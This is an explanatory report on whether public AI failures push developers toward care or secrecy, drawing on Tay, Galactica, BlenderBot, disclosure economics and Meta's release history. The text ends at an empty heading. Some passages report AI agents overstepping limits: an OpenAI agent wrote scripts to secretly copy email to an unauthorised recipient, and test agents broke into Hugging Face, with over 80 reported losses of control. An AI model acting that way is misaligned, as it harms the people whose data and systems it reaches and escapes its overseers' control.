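# Whether public failures make AI developers more careful or more secretive

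## What counts as a public failure, and what do care and secrecy look like?

A public failure is a mistake that an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes where everyone can see it, such as a chatbot insulting its users or a search engine telling someone to put glue on a pizza. The company responsible can take more care with its next system by testing it for longer and releasing it more slowly. It can also become more secretive by dropping public trials, publishing less detailed documents or keeping its staff quiet, and it can do both at once. Its choice affects regulators, researchers and ordinary users, who learn what AI gets wrong partly by seeing it fail.

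Most of the systems involved are language models or products built on them. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers feed a network of simple processing units a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. These strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

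This way of building software makes failures hard to foresee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in real use. A company can therefore test in good faith and still fail in public, so a failure on its own is weak evidence of carelessness.

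### What outsiders can see

How much outsiders learn about a model depends on how the developer offers it. A research demo is a free public trial of an experimental model, offered to show the developer's research rather than as a product. Anyone can enter text and read the output, and the developer can shut the demo down within hours. A product launch gives outsiders much the same view through a chat window or search page, but it reaches far more people, some of whom will rely on the answers. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks release methods from fully closed to fully open and points out that this kind of hosted access mostly limits people to simple probing of inputs and outputs.

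Researchers and businesses with paid access usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests. They can ask thousands of questions automatically and sometimes adapt the model to their needs. The developer keeps the weights, sees what each customer asks, and can end a customer's access. Outsiders can still learn things the developer didn't disclose. Solaiman recounts that researchers used a testing tool built by the research collective EleutherAI to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API.

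An open-weight release makes a model's trained parameters public. Outsiders can then run the model on their own machines, study its internals and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The training data may still be private. Even when the weights are public, most people lack the hardware to run large models, which is one reason *Beyond Release* (2025) treats release and access as separate matters.

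*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes the kinds of access an auditor can have to an AI system. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, which is all that a demo, a product or a basic API allows. White-box access extends to the weights and everything else inside the system, and grey-box access covers the partial views in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers things like source code, details of the training data and the findings of internal tests. A developer may release a model's weights with hardly any account of how it tested the model, or keep a model behind a paywall but publish a long system card describing its tests, risks and safeguards. "Open" and "closed" are therefore rough terms, and it is worth checking exactly what a company has opened.

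### Public failures from 2016 to 2026

A public failure is a mistake or harm by an AI system that outsiders see and that embarrasses its developer. This is different from an AI incident, which *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could do such harm. A chatbot that gets an astronomy fact wrong in its own advertisement is a public failure but hardly an incident. Incidents are not public failures if nobody outside the company notices the harm.

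Sometimes the developer decides whether a failure becomes public. On 18 November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed that some weeks earlier one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so outsiders would have seen nothing if OpenAI had kept quiet. Secrecy can therefore keep failures out of the record that people use to judge how often AI fails.

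Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual starting point for that record. Microsoft unveiled the experimental bot on a Wednesday, and by the Friday, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, its head of research was apologising for what the bot had tweeted. Nine later episodes mark the way from there to the autumn of 2026:

- March 2016: Microsoft apologised for Tay's offensive tweets, two days after launch.
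- November 2022: Meta withdrew its demo of Galactica, a language model for science, after three days.
- February 2023: Google advertised its chatbot Bard with an answer that contained an error about a space telescope.
- October 2023: A driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.
- February 2024: Google paused Gemini's pictures of people after users posted historically false ones.
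- May 2024: Google's AI Overviews, written answers above its search results, recommended glue on pizza.
- May 2025: xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
- July 2026: OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- September 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways.
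- November 2026: California sued OpenAI over the July attack.

The September entry comes from the Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, and the November one from the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Care and secrecy

Care means taking steps that lower the chance of a failure or the harm it does. Its signs include longer testing before launch and more red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave. A careful developer may also release to a few users first, fix faults quickly, or delay a launch or pause a training run when something looks wrong. Outsiders can see some of this, such as a delayed launch or a removed feature, but they have to rely on the company's own account of most of the testing.

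Secrecy means steps that reduce what outsiders can see. The signs are fewer demos, withheld model weights, system cards that are late or less informative than previous ones, vague accounts of incidents, and staff who aren't allowed to discuss their work. Unreported incidents are harder for outsiders to notice than missing documents.

A single act can be both careful and secretive. A company that withholds a model's weights makes the model harder to misuse but also harder to study. Solaiman lists three reasons why developers hold back the code and technical papers that would let others rebuild a system: competition, intellectual property and fear of misuse. Only fear of misuse has to do with care, and outsiders can't tell from the withholding which reason lies behind it.

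Care and secrecy therefore vary separately, and AI history has examples of every combination.

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | GPT-2 (2019): OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. | GPT-3 (2020): OpenAI kept the weights and offered an API, through which it could monitor use. |
| Careless | Tay (2016): Microsoft let the public talk to an experimental bot, which failed in full view within days. | OpenAI's agent tests (2026), as California alleges: the company tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and withheld details of what went wrong. |

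The table sorts decisions, not companies, so OpenAI appears in three of the four cells. The bottom row also involves some judgement. Tay counts as careless because of its result, whatever Microsoft had tried beforehand. No court has ruled on California's allegations, as IBTimes UK noted in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI disputes them, and a spokesperson told reporters that its response to the July attack had been "extensive and transparent", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

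### Telling cause from coincidence

That dispute is typical of the evidence. Outsiders mostly hear that a company is being careful from the company itself, and that it is being secretive from someone else. After the July attack, OpenAI said it was moving its tests to "more isolated" environments, the Los Angeles Times reported, but few people outside the company can check. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 of those cases public, according to a summary of the complaint in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, and it took a state investigation to reveal the difference.

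Outside evaluators, independent organisations that test a developer's models or investigate its incidents, could narrow it. Inc. Russia reported that, around the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced it would give four of them access to its internal systems but reserved the right to withhold some material for security and intellectual property reasons.

Counts of failures also depend on who disclosed what, so a company that reports everything will look worse than one that reports nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, found that the type of disclosure accounted for much of the apparent pattern in its 336 main records, and it says the records should not be read as failure rates.

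Even if outsiders could measure care and secrecy perfectly, they would still have to work out why a company changed. The companies that failed in public in these years also faced fiercer competition and new laws, and either could have produced the same behaviour. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, and in the same month California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of the July attack, as Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* recounts. Either the attack or the prospect of an investigation may have prompted the framework, and the timing alone doesn't show which. The two explanations also overlap, since there would have been no investigation without the attack.

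The largest study of the question so far has the same limitation. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched AI incidents with the risk warnings that companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where a misleading statement can bring legal liability. The study had filings from both before and after 1,901 incidents. For 68% of those in 2022, the company had not warned of that kind of risk either before or after the incident. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies had plainly become more forthcoming to investors. But the fall followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with two European laws and a US executive order on AI, and the researchers could not separate the effects of these events.

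The study's more detailed results hint that companies weren't mainly reacting to their own incidents, since the changes in their warnings mostly don't cluster around those incidents. When an incident exposed a kind of risk that the company had never mentioned, the company later disclosed that risk in only 9% of cases. Only 1% of all the incidents led a company to revise its warnings in terms specific to what had happened, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their filings at all. Warnings about many kinds of risk rose together after ChatGPT appeared, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a common shock rather than the effect of any single rule. These results cover warnings to investors and are not direct evidence about testing. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Google's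 parent, Alphabet.

Outside pressure can also lead developers to take more care after a failure. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Meta gave up face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved the company's $650 million settlement of a privacy case. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

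A change is better evidence of a failure's effect if it comes soon afterwards, ideally before any new law or rival product, and concerns the thing that went wrong. If the change continues a trend that was already under way, the failure is less likely to have caused it. Solaiman found that developers had been closing or limiting access to language models more often since GPT-2's staged release in 2019, well before Meta withdrew Galactica. A company that became more closed in 2023 may therefore just have been following its industry.

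Comparing a developer with others that had no public failure helps to test whether the failure led it to cut back its demos. If the others cut back at the same time, competition or the law is the likelier explanation. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that has never failed may still have learnt from a rival's failure.

Motives are clearest in internal documents, such as a message postponing a launch for fear of another Tay, or one cancelling a system card because a competitor might read it. Companies seldom publish these, but in the discovery stage of a lawsuit each side must hand over relevant documents. If California's case reaches that stage, it may show why OpenAI changed its testing after July.

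## Why would an embarrassing failure change how a company tests and publishes?

A public failure costs a company money at once, in lost sales and repairs, and may cost it more later if customers stop trusting it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, note that economists have long regarded reputations and brand names as private ways to make firms keep their promises when nobody else enforces them. Reputation matters a lot for AI because most customers can't inspect a language model and have to rely on the developer's name.

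A company's expected loss from a public failure is the damage the failure would do to the company multiplied by the chance that it happens. That chance is the probability that the system has a serious flaw multiplied by the probability that outsiders would notice the flaw if it existed. The company can lower the first probability by being more careful and the second by being more secretive. Halving either one reduces its expected loss by the same amount, but users are much better off if the flaw isn't there.

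Testing takes staff, computing power and time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Secrecy means giving up the publicity of a free demo and the help of outside researchers who would have found faults without pay. An embarrassing failure can make managers more willing to accept these drawbacks by showing them that a failure hurts the company more than they thought.

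### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer is about to release a chatbot that has a 0.20 chance of containing a serious flaw. Extra testing costs 2 units, which could be millions of dollars, and reduces that chance to 0.10. A flaw surfaces with probability 0.8 if the developer is open and 0.3 if it is closed. Openness is worth 5 units to the developer. It doesn't mind risk as such, so it picks the option with the best average result.

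A developer that tests and stays open has a 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 chance of a public failure. If it would lose 50 from that failure, its expected loss is 4. Testing subtracts another 2 and openness adds 5, for a total of −1. The table shows the same calculation for every choice, with the best result in each column in bold.

| Choice | Chance of public failure | Loss of 10 | Loss of 50 | Loss of 150 | Loss of 150, testing costs 10 |
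|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested, open | 0.16 | **3.4** | −3 | −19 | −19 |
| Tested, open | 0.08 | 2.2 | **−1** | −9 | −17 |
| Untested, closed | 0.06 | −0.6 | −3 | −9 | **−9** |
| Tested, closed | 0.03 | −2.3 | −3.5 | **−6.5** | −14.5 |

If a failure would cause a loss of only 10, the developer does best to release the chatbot untested and accept the ridicule. Testing becomes worthwhile once the loss passes 25. Above 100, the developer does best to be secretive as well as test.

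The last column is more worrying. When testing costs 10, the developer closes and doesn't test. If it had to stay open, it would still test, since −17 is better than −19. Testing saves an open developer 12 in expected losses but a closed one only 4.5, because most of the closed developer's flaws would have stayed hidden anyway.

A bigger loss can even put an end to testing that was already happening. Let testing cost 3.5. At a loss of 50 the developer tests and stays open, for a result of −2.5. At a loss of 100 that choice gives −6.5, while skipping the tests and closing gives −6. The reason is in the table's second column: the careful, open developer has a 0.08 chance of failing in public and the careless, closed one only 0.06, so every increase in the loss hurts the careful one more. (At a loss of 150 testing pays again, but the developer stays closed.)

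With the same chances, a count of public failures would wrongly make careless, closed developers look safer than careful, open ones. Out of 100 chatbots from the careless developers, 20 would have a serious flaw and 6 would fail in public. Out of 100 from the careful ones, 10 would have a serious flaw, but 8 would fail in public.

One remedy is an extra penalty only for failures the developer tried to hide. In the earlier example where testing costs 2 and the loss is 150, testing and closing beats testing and staying open by 2.5. A developer that tests and closes has a 0.03 chance that a hidden flaw surfaces, so a penalty of more than 2.5 ÷ 0.03, or about 83, makes it better to test and stay open. The penalty has to rise steeply if the developer gets better at hiding flaws. If flaws at a closed developer surfaced with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the penalty would have to exceed 550.

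### Hiding to avoid punishment

Economists who study law enforcement have analysed a similar problem for decades. They call spending on not getting caught "avoidance". Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) give the examples of drivers who install radar detectors and companies that hide information about their price-fixing meetings. AI developers face much the same calculation, although releasing an embarrassing chatbot is not a crime and keeping a model closed is usually legal.

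The standard argument for very high fines is that they let the authorities catch fewer people, and so spend less, without encouraging crime. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that the highest possible fine isn't necessarily best if offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught, because that spending is a waste for society.

*On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates* (Friehe and Miceli, 2016) models an offender who chooses how much to spend on avoiding detection, *x*, to minimize *ps* + *x*, where *s* is the fine and *p* is the chance of detection, which falls as *x* rises. The offender keeps spending until the last dollar of avoidance saves exactly a dollar in expected fines. A higher fine makes any reduction in *p* more valuable, so the offender spends more on avoidance. This result assumes that offenders are risk-neutral, that each extra dollar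 of avoidance lowers *p* by less than the one before, and that the authorities don't change how hard they look.

If the authorities change how hard they look when fines rise, offenders' efforts to avoid detection can rise or fall. In Friehe and Miceli's model, a higher fine can lead to more crime, but only if the authorities respond by looking less hard. For AI, this suggests that it matters whether journalists and regulators keep investigating once public failures become more damaging to companies.

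In *Deterrence and avoidance*, Nussim and Tabbach (2009) also find that harsher punishment or tougher enforcement can increase crime when offenders can act to avoid punishment. They recommend making the legal alternative more attractive, which reduces both crime and avoidance. In the worked example, this means making openness more valuable. At a loss of 150, raising the value of openness from 5 to anything above 7.5 makes testing and staying open the best choice without any penalty.

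Counting arrests has the same problem as counting public failures. *Detection avoidance and deterrence* (Langlais, 2006) describes conditions in which tougher policies lead to fewer arrests even though people may be committing more crimes.

### Owning up

A developer that has found a flaw can also report it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed that offenders will turn themselves in if the certain penalty for confessing is no more than the penalty for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 0.3, the penalty for confessing has to be at least 70% lower. Setting it exactly 70% lower deters people just as well as before, because the average penalty is unchanged. The authorities save money, since they needn't look for people who have confessed, and offenders know what penalty they will face. The result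 assumes that offenders know the penalties and their own chances of getting caught.

Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people still keep quiet. The discount for confessing may be too small, and they think it often is. Some people underestimate the risk or don't realise they have done anything wrong. Others know they are unlikely to get caught.

Nobody can also reduce the embarrassment of a public failure to reward a developer for disclosing it. In the worked example, a closed developer that finds a flaw expects to lose 0.3 × 150 = 45 by hiding it. If announcing the flaw means losing the full 150, the developer will keep quiet unless the extra penalty for hiding reaches 350, far more than the 83 that made openness the better policy before anyone knew whether there was a flaw. A developer could therefore sincerely promise openness and later be tempted to break that promise.

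By contrast, the developer would report confidentially to a regulator if doing so cost less than 45. This is one argument for reporting laws. It is also an argument for legal protection, or "safe harbour", which participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested to encourage developers to disclose risks.

People who report themselves also don't spend money on hiding, as Innes (2001) points out in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*. But Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, found that when some violators are easier to catch than others, the best scheme doesn't get everyone to confess, and often targets only those at high risk of getting caught. The companies best at hiding things may well be the ones that stay silent. Reduced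 penalties for confessing can also backfire. In a model of price-fixing by Jensen and colleagues, higher fines could lead cartels to overcharge by more, but only when there was a leniency programme for those who confess.

### When silence looks suspicious

So far, the only drawback of secrecy has been losing the benefits of openness. But customers may wonder what a silent company is hiding, and according to a well-known argument, that suspicion alone should force companies to disclose everything.

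Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to explain why sellers disclose quality. A box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say nothing, but may not lie. If there is no label, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even with no competitors.

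With many sellers, the argument is called "unravelling". *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that the firm with the best news discloses it, which makes buyers think less of the firms that stay silent. The firm with the second-best news then discloses too, and so on. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. If the argument applied to AI, customers would assume the worst about any model without a system card, and a failure that made them more suspicious would lead to more disclosure.

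The argument depends on strong assumptions: disclosure is free, buyers can check what the seller tells them, and buyers know that the seller has the information. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a claim that a product will make the buyer happy. A developer's claim that its chatbot is safe is closer to the second. He argues that when a product's quality is hard to check but its breakdowns are easy to see, sellers will offer full warranties and buyers will be suspicious of anything less. An AI developer could similarly promise to cover its customers' losses, if the two sides could agree on what counts as a breakdown.

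*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold even information that is not a trade secret. In one of them, outsiders don't know whether the manager has anything to disclose. Suppose that, of 100 developers, 60 never ran a certain safety test, 20 ran it and passed, and 20 ran it and failed. The 20 that passed publish their results. Only a quarter of the 80 silent developers are hiding a failure, so customers have no reason to assume the worst about any one of them. A rule requiring developers to run the test, and not just to publish what they find, would therefore make silence much more revealing.

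A company may also stay silent to keep information from rivals. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, a later article by Dye, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the value of a firm's future cash flows. A detailed account of how a developer trained and tested a model could fit that definition if competitors can copy the methods. Customers who know this have less reason to take silence as bad news, so the unravelling can stop.

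### What the example leaves out

The numbers in the worked example could change for several reasons. Secrecy may damage staff morale, and unhappy employees may leak, which would raise a closed developer's chance of exposure above 0.3. Secrecy may also make it harder to recruit researchers who want to publish. Business customers may refuse to buy a model without documents about its testing, which would make openness worth far more than 5. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that disclosure can reassure policymakers and a developer's own board and safety teams. But copying by rivals reduces the value of openness, and if they can copy enough, that value could be negative.

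The example also leaves out that testing can hurt the company that does it. A record of a known flaw can become evidence of negligence in a lawsuit, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies hide the findings of their investigations for this reason.

The example counts only the developer's loss. Its biggest omission is the harm to other people, which may have little to do with that loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A chatbot that insults its users can make the news within hours, but one that gives slightly worse advice to thousands of people may never embarrass anyone. Fear of a public failure gives its developer little reason to fix that flaw.

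## What did Meta do after it withdrew Galactica?

Meta kept sharing its work after it withdrew Galactica, but it stopped running public demos of its main language models. It released another large language model three months later, and for a few months it made people apply for the weights. By July 2023 it was giving a model away to businesses as well as researchers. It went on publishing detailed papers about its main models until 2025.

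### What went wrong with Galactica

Galactica was a language model for scientists. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Galactica* as a better way than search engines to deal with the large volume of new research. A scientist would ask the model for a summary, an equation or a citation instead of searching through papers. The team trained it on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. The largest version had 120 billion parameters, or weights.

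Galactica did well on standard tests. It got 68.2% of a set of technical equations right, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3, and solved 20.4% of a set of hard maths problems, against 8.8% for Google's much larger PaLM. Taylor and colleagues had also marked every reference in the training text, so that the model learned to predict which paper a passage should cite. But it didn't look papers up, so it could produce a convincing reference to a paper that didn't exist. The team knew that language models can blend pieces of information together, a fault called hallucination.

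The public demo opened on Tuesday 15 November 2022, and scientists were sharing its mistakes within hours. An MIT Technology Review article, quoted in Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism*, reported that the demo made up papers, sometimes crediting them to real authors, and wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about protein complexes. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* recounts that users also got it to claim that land squids exist and that 29 is the highest prime number. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, asked it about their own fields and found that it used the right terms but mixed up related algorithms. These errors are more worrying than an article about bears in space, because only someone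 who already knows the subject would notice them.

The demo's filter was too strict in some cases and too loose in others. Searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. The filter also blocked articles about naked mole rats but allowed instructions for making a bomb from fertiliser.

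Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warned that Galactica's text would end up in real scientific submissions and that researchers would be cited for papers they never wrote. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, had Galactica write an encyclopedia article about him and judged 85% of the information false. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) collected these complaints and the reply from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun said Galactica was a demo, not a finished product, and compared it to a driving assistant, which helps drivers but doesn't replace them.

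Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November. Some accounts give its run as two days and others as three, depending on whether they count the day it opened. LeCun tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" In a politer official statement, Meta thanked people for their feedback, said it had "paused" the demo and added that the models were still available to researchers who wanted to reproduce the paper's results.

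Meta hadn't recalled the model. Snoswell and Burgess noted that anyone could still use the code. Years later, people could still run the models themselves. Someone with the right hardware could therefore still mass-produce fake papers, while a biologist with only a web browser could no longer check the model's output about biology. The withdrawal did little to prevent deliberate misuse, but it stopped casual visitors from mistaking Galactica for a reference work, which Meta later gave as its reason for the withdrawal.

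### Was Meta right to withdraw it?

In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Ng (2022) praised the team for responding quickly and in good faith. He found the research impressive but would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the launch, perhaps with trials limited to a few users. Snoswell and Burgess pointed out that earlier that year Meta had dissolved its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for potential harms to society from the company's products.

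The opposite view is that science lost a useful test. The blogger who quoted MIT Technology Review mocked LeCun for blaming critics for a decision Meta itself had made, but also wanted the demo back so that more people could play with it. The Decoder argued that stopping work on Galactica wouldn't solve the problem, since researchers might turn to general language models that were even less accurate.

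OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and it also hallucinated, as Galactica had. *Who Killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024) reports that LeCun argued in 2024 that language models had helped scientific publishing instead of destroying it as the critics predicted. This was his opinion, not a measurement. Even if he was right, it would only show that the critics exaggerated the danger. A demo can be worth taking down because it gives people bad answers, whether or not it threatens science as a whole.

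Meta could also have fixed the demo and brought it back. The project's leader, Ross Taylor, told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that the team had raised the demo's "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. In remarks quoted by Willison (2023), Taylor said that his team of eight was overstretched and had released a base model, one without further training to make it behave, "without checks". The team had relied on four warnings about hallucinations. Meta could have lowered the temperature, done some testing and limited the demo to a smaller group of users.

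Public criticism was probably a large part of why Meta withdrew Galactica, and nearly every account treats it as the cause, but it may not have been the only reason. Taylor, the person best placed to know, told Lambert that people would be astonished by the true reasons the demo came down, and that he wasn't sure he could talk about them.

### Why BlenderBot 3 stayed online

Three months before Galactica, another demo had embarrassed Meta, but the company kept it running. Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet, to the American public on 5 August 2022. Within days it was insulting Meta and, as Fortune (2022) reported, repeating stereotypes about Jews.

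Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, admitted that some of the chatbot's replies were "painful" to see. But in a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), she argued that public demos were important for building robust chatbots that could eventually become products. Her colleagues had written in the original post that researchers couldn't foresee every conversation in the laboratory. The demo had already collected 70,000 conversations. A quarter of the participants had given feedback on a total of 260,000 of the bot's messages, and had flagged 0.11% of them, fewer than 300, as inappropriate. The true number may have been higher, since people who enjoy provoking a chatbot are unlikely to report its replies. Still, the figures show that a demo can behave acceptably nearly all the time and embarrass its developer anyway, because a single bad reply is enough for a news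 story.

Meta was also better prepared for BlenderBot to fail. Users had to be adults, confirm that they understood the bot was for research and entertainment, and promise not to deliberately provoke offensive replies. They could mark a bad message with a thumbs-down, which gave Meta data to improve the next version, and a rude reply counted as a research finding. Galactica's team also wanted data, about the questions scientists would ask. But Meta had advertised Galactica as able to summarise papers and solve maths problems, so a false answer counted against the whole idea.

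Meta didn't remove all its chatbots when it withdrew Galactica. BlenderBot was still available in January 2023, according to Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?*, although Meta restricted it more than OpenAI restricted ChatGPT. LeCun called BlenderBot boring "because it was made safe", according to the Lifeboat Foundation's copy of *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. For example, it would change the subject if a user asked about religion.

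### Demos, weights and papers

The table shows what Meta offered the public with six of its models.

| Model | Public access at launch | Weights | Technical paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 (August 2022) | Demo for adults in the US, which stayed online | Free for smaller versions, by application for the largest | Yes |
| Galactica (November 2022) | Demo for everyone, which Meta soon withdrew | Available, and still available after the withdrawal | Yes |
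| LLaMA (February 2023) | None | By application | Yes |
| Voicebox (June 2023) | Recorded samples only | Withheld | Yes |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | None from Meta | Free, including for most businesses | Yes |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Through Meta's own products | Free, with licence conditions | No |

LLaMA had no public demo, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Researchers had to apply for access, and Meta AI (2023) said it would decide "on a case-by-case basis" who could have the model, to prevent misuse. Requiring applications was already Meta's normal practice for its biggest models, and Galactica was the exception, so this requirement was not clearly a reaction to Galactica's withdrawal. Meta had promised academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories access to the largest BlenderBot, and the list for LLaMA was almost exactly the same. It had also shared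 another large model with researchers in May 2022.

Anyone could download the smaller versions of BlenderBot 3, but people had to apply for even the smallest LLaMA. Meta may have tightened its rules because of what it learned from Galactica, or because small models had improved so much. Meta reported that a LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion, on most tests.

The restrictions failed about a week after the release, when someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The form hadn't been much of a barrier anyway, according to AI Archive's *A Story of Rise and Fall*, whose author got access without any relevant affiliation.

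In June 2023 Meta described Voicebox, a speech generator that could imitate a voice from a two-second recording, but withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. A month later it released the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Meta would hardly have released Llama 2 if it were simply becoming more secretive. More likely, it judged each model separately and thought that convincing imitations of people's voices were more dangerous than text.

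Meta also kept running demos of other kinds of research. In April 2023, it let anyone try Segment Anything, a tool for picking out objects in pictures. The tool's mistakes, such as badly drawn outlines, were much less embarrassing than Galactica's essay on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

Meta published long technical papers with LLaMA and Llama 2, and another on Llama 3 in 2024. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it offered a blog post and a model card but no comparable report. Outsiders could download the model and test it, but they learned much less about how Meta had made it. People could easily overlook this loss of openness because the weights were still available.

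Meta reversed its policy of releasing model weights with Muse Spark, which succeeded Llama 4 in April 2026. People could use the model through Meta's app and website but couldn't download it. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* said Meta had "clammed up" and left the lead in open models to Chinese laboratories. The reversal was only partial, because the Hindustan Times reported that Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer in August.

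### What Meta's staff said about the lessons

A year after the withdrawal, Pineau said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect from Galactica and had applied the lessons to its next models. One lesson was to publish a guide to responsible use, as Meta did for Llama 2 but not for Galactica. If she was right that this lesson came from Galactica, it is a small but clear case of a public failure making a developer more careful.

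Her account of the launch is less convincing. She described it as low-key and said that people had wrongly treated a research project as a product. But they were judging Galactica by what LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had told them it could do. On the day of the launch, he tweeted that users could type some text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

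LeCun himself linked LLaMA's restricted release to Galactica. When someone asked why researchers had to fill in a form, he answered that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people had attacked it and claimed it would destroy the fabric of society. His answer is rare direct evidence that a failure made a developer less open, but it was a sarcastic reply on social media from someone still angry with Galactica's critics, and it doesn't match the official explanation about misuse. Meta had also used an application form for BlenderBot before Galactica, so Galactica may have confirmed the company's preference for such forms but can't have created it.

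Taylor remembered Meta as cautious long before Galactica. After Meta bought Papers with Code, a website he had co-founded that matches research papers with their code, Meta's leaders refused to let the site host models because of the legal risk.

### Did Meta have more to lose than OpenAI?

In January 2023, when ChatGPT was already a sensation, LeCun offered a general explanation for why it hadn't come from Meta or Google. He tweeted that established companies releasing impressive but flawed demos "have less to gain and more to lose than cash-hungry startups". Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative* recounts that he insisted the big companies could have released something similar and had chosen not to.

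In terms of the previous section's worked example, LeCun was saying that Meta stood to lose more from the same public failure and valued openness less. Some people who disagreed with him about Galactica accepted something similar. Ng thought distrust of Meta explained some of the hostility, and noted that Stability AI, a little-known company, had faced little criticism for releasing an image generator with few safeguards. Taylor thought the breakthrough was always going to come from a company with less "reputational baggage", since people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election.

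Galactica and ChatGPT are close to a natural experiment because they appeared two weeks apart and both made things up, but the products differed as well as the companies. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback, given it a friendly chat window and warned about its errors in the announcement. It also hadn't aimed the product at scientists, who are unusually good at spotting false citations. Taylor thought the chat window was a large part of ChatGPT's success.

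LeCun's claim that Meta could have done the same but wouldn't is also too simple. Meta had released two demos that year, and one of them was still online. Taylor recalled that language models weren't a priority for the company at the time, so some of what LeCun presented as prudence may have been a lack of interest.

### Failure or competition?

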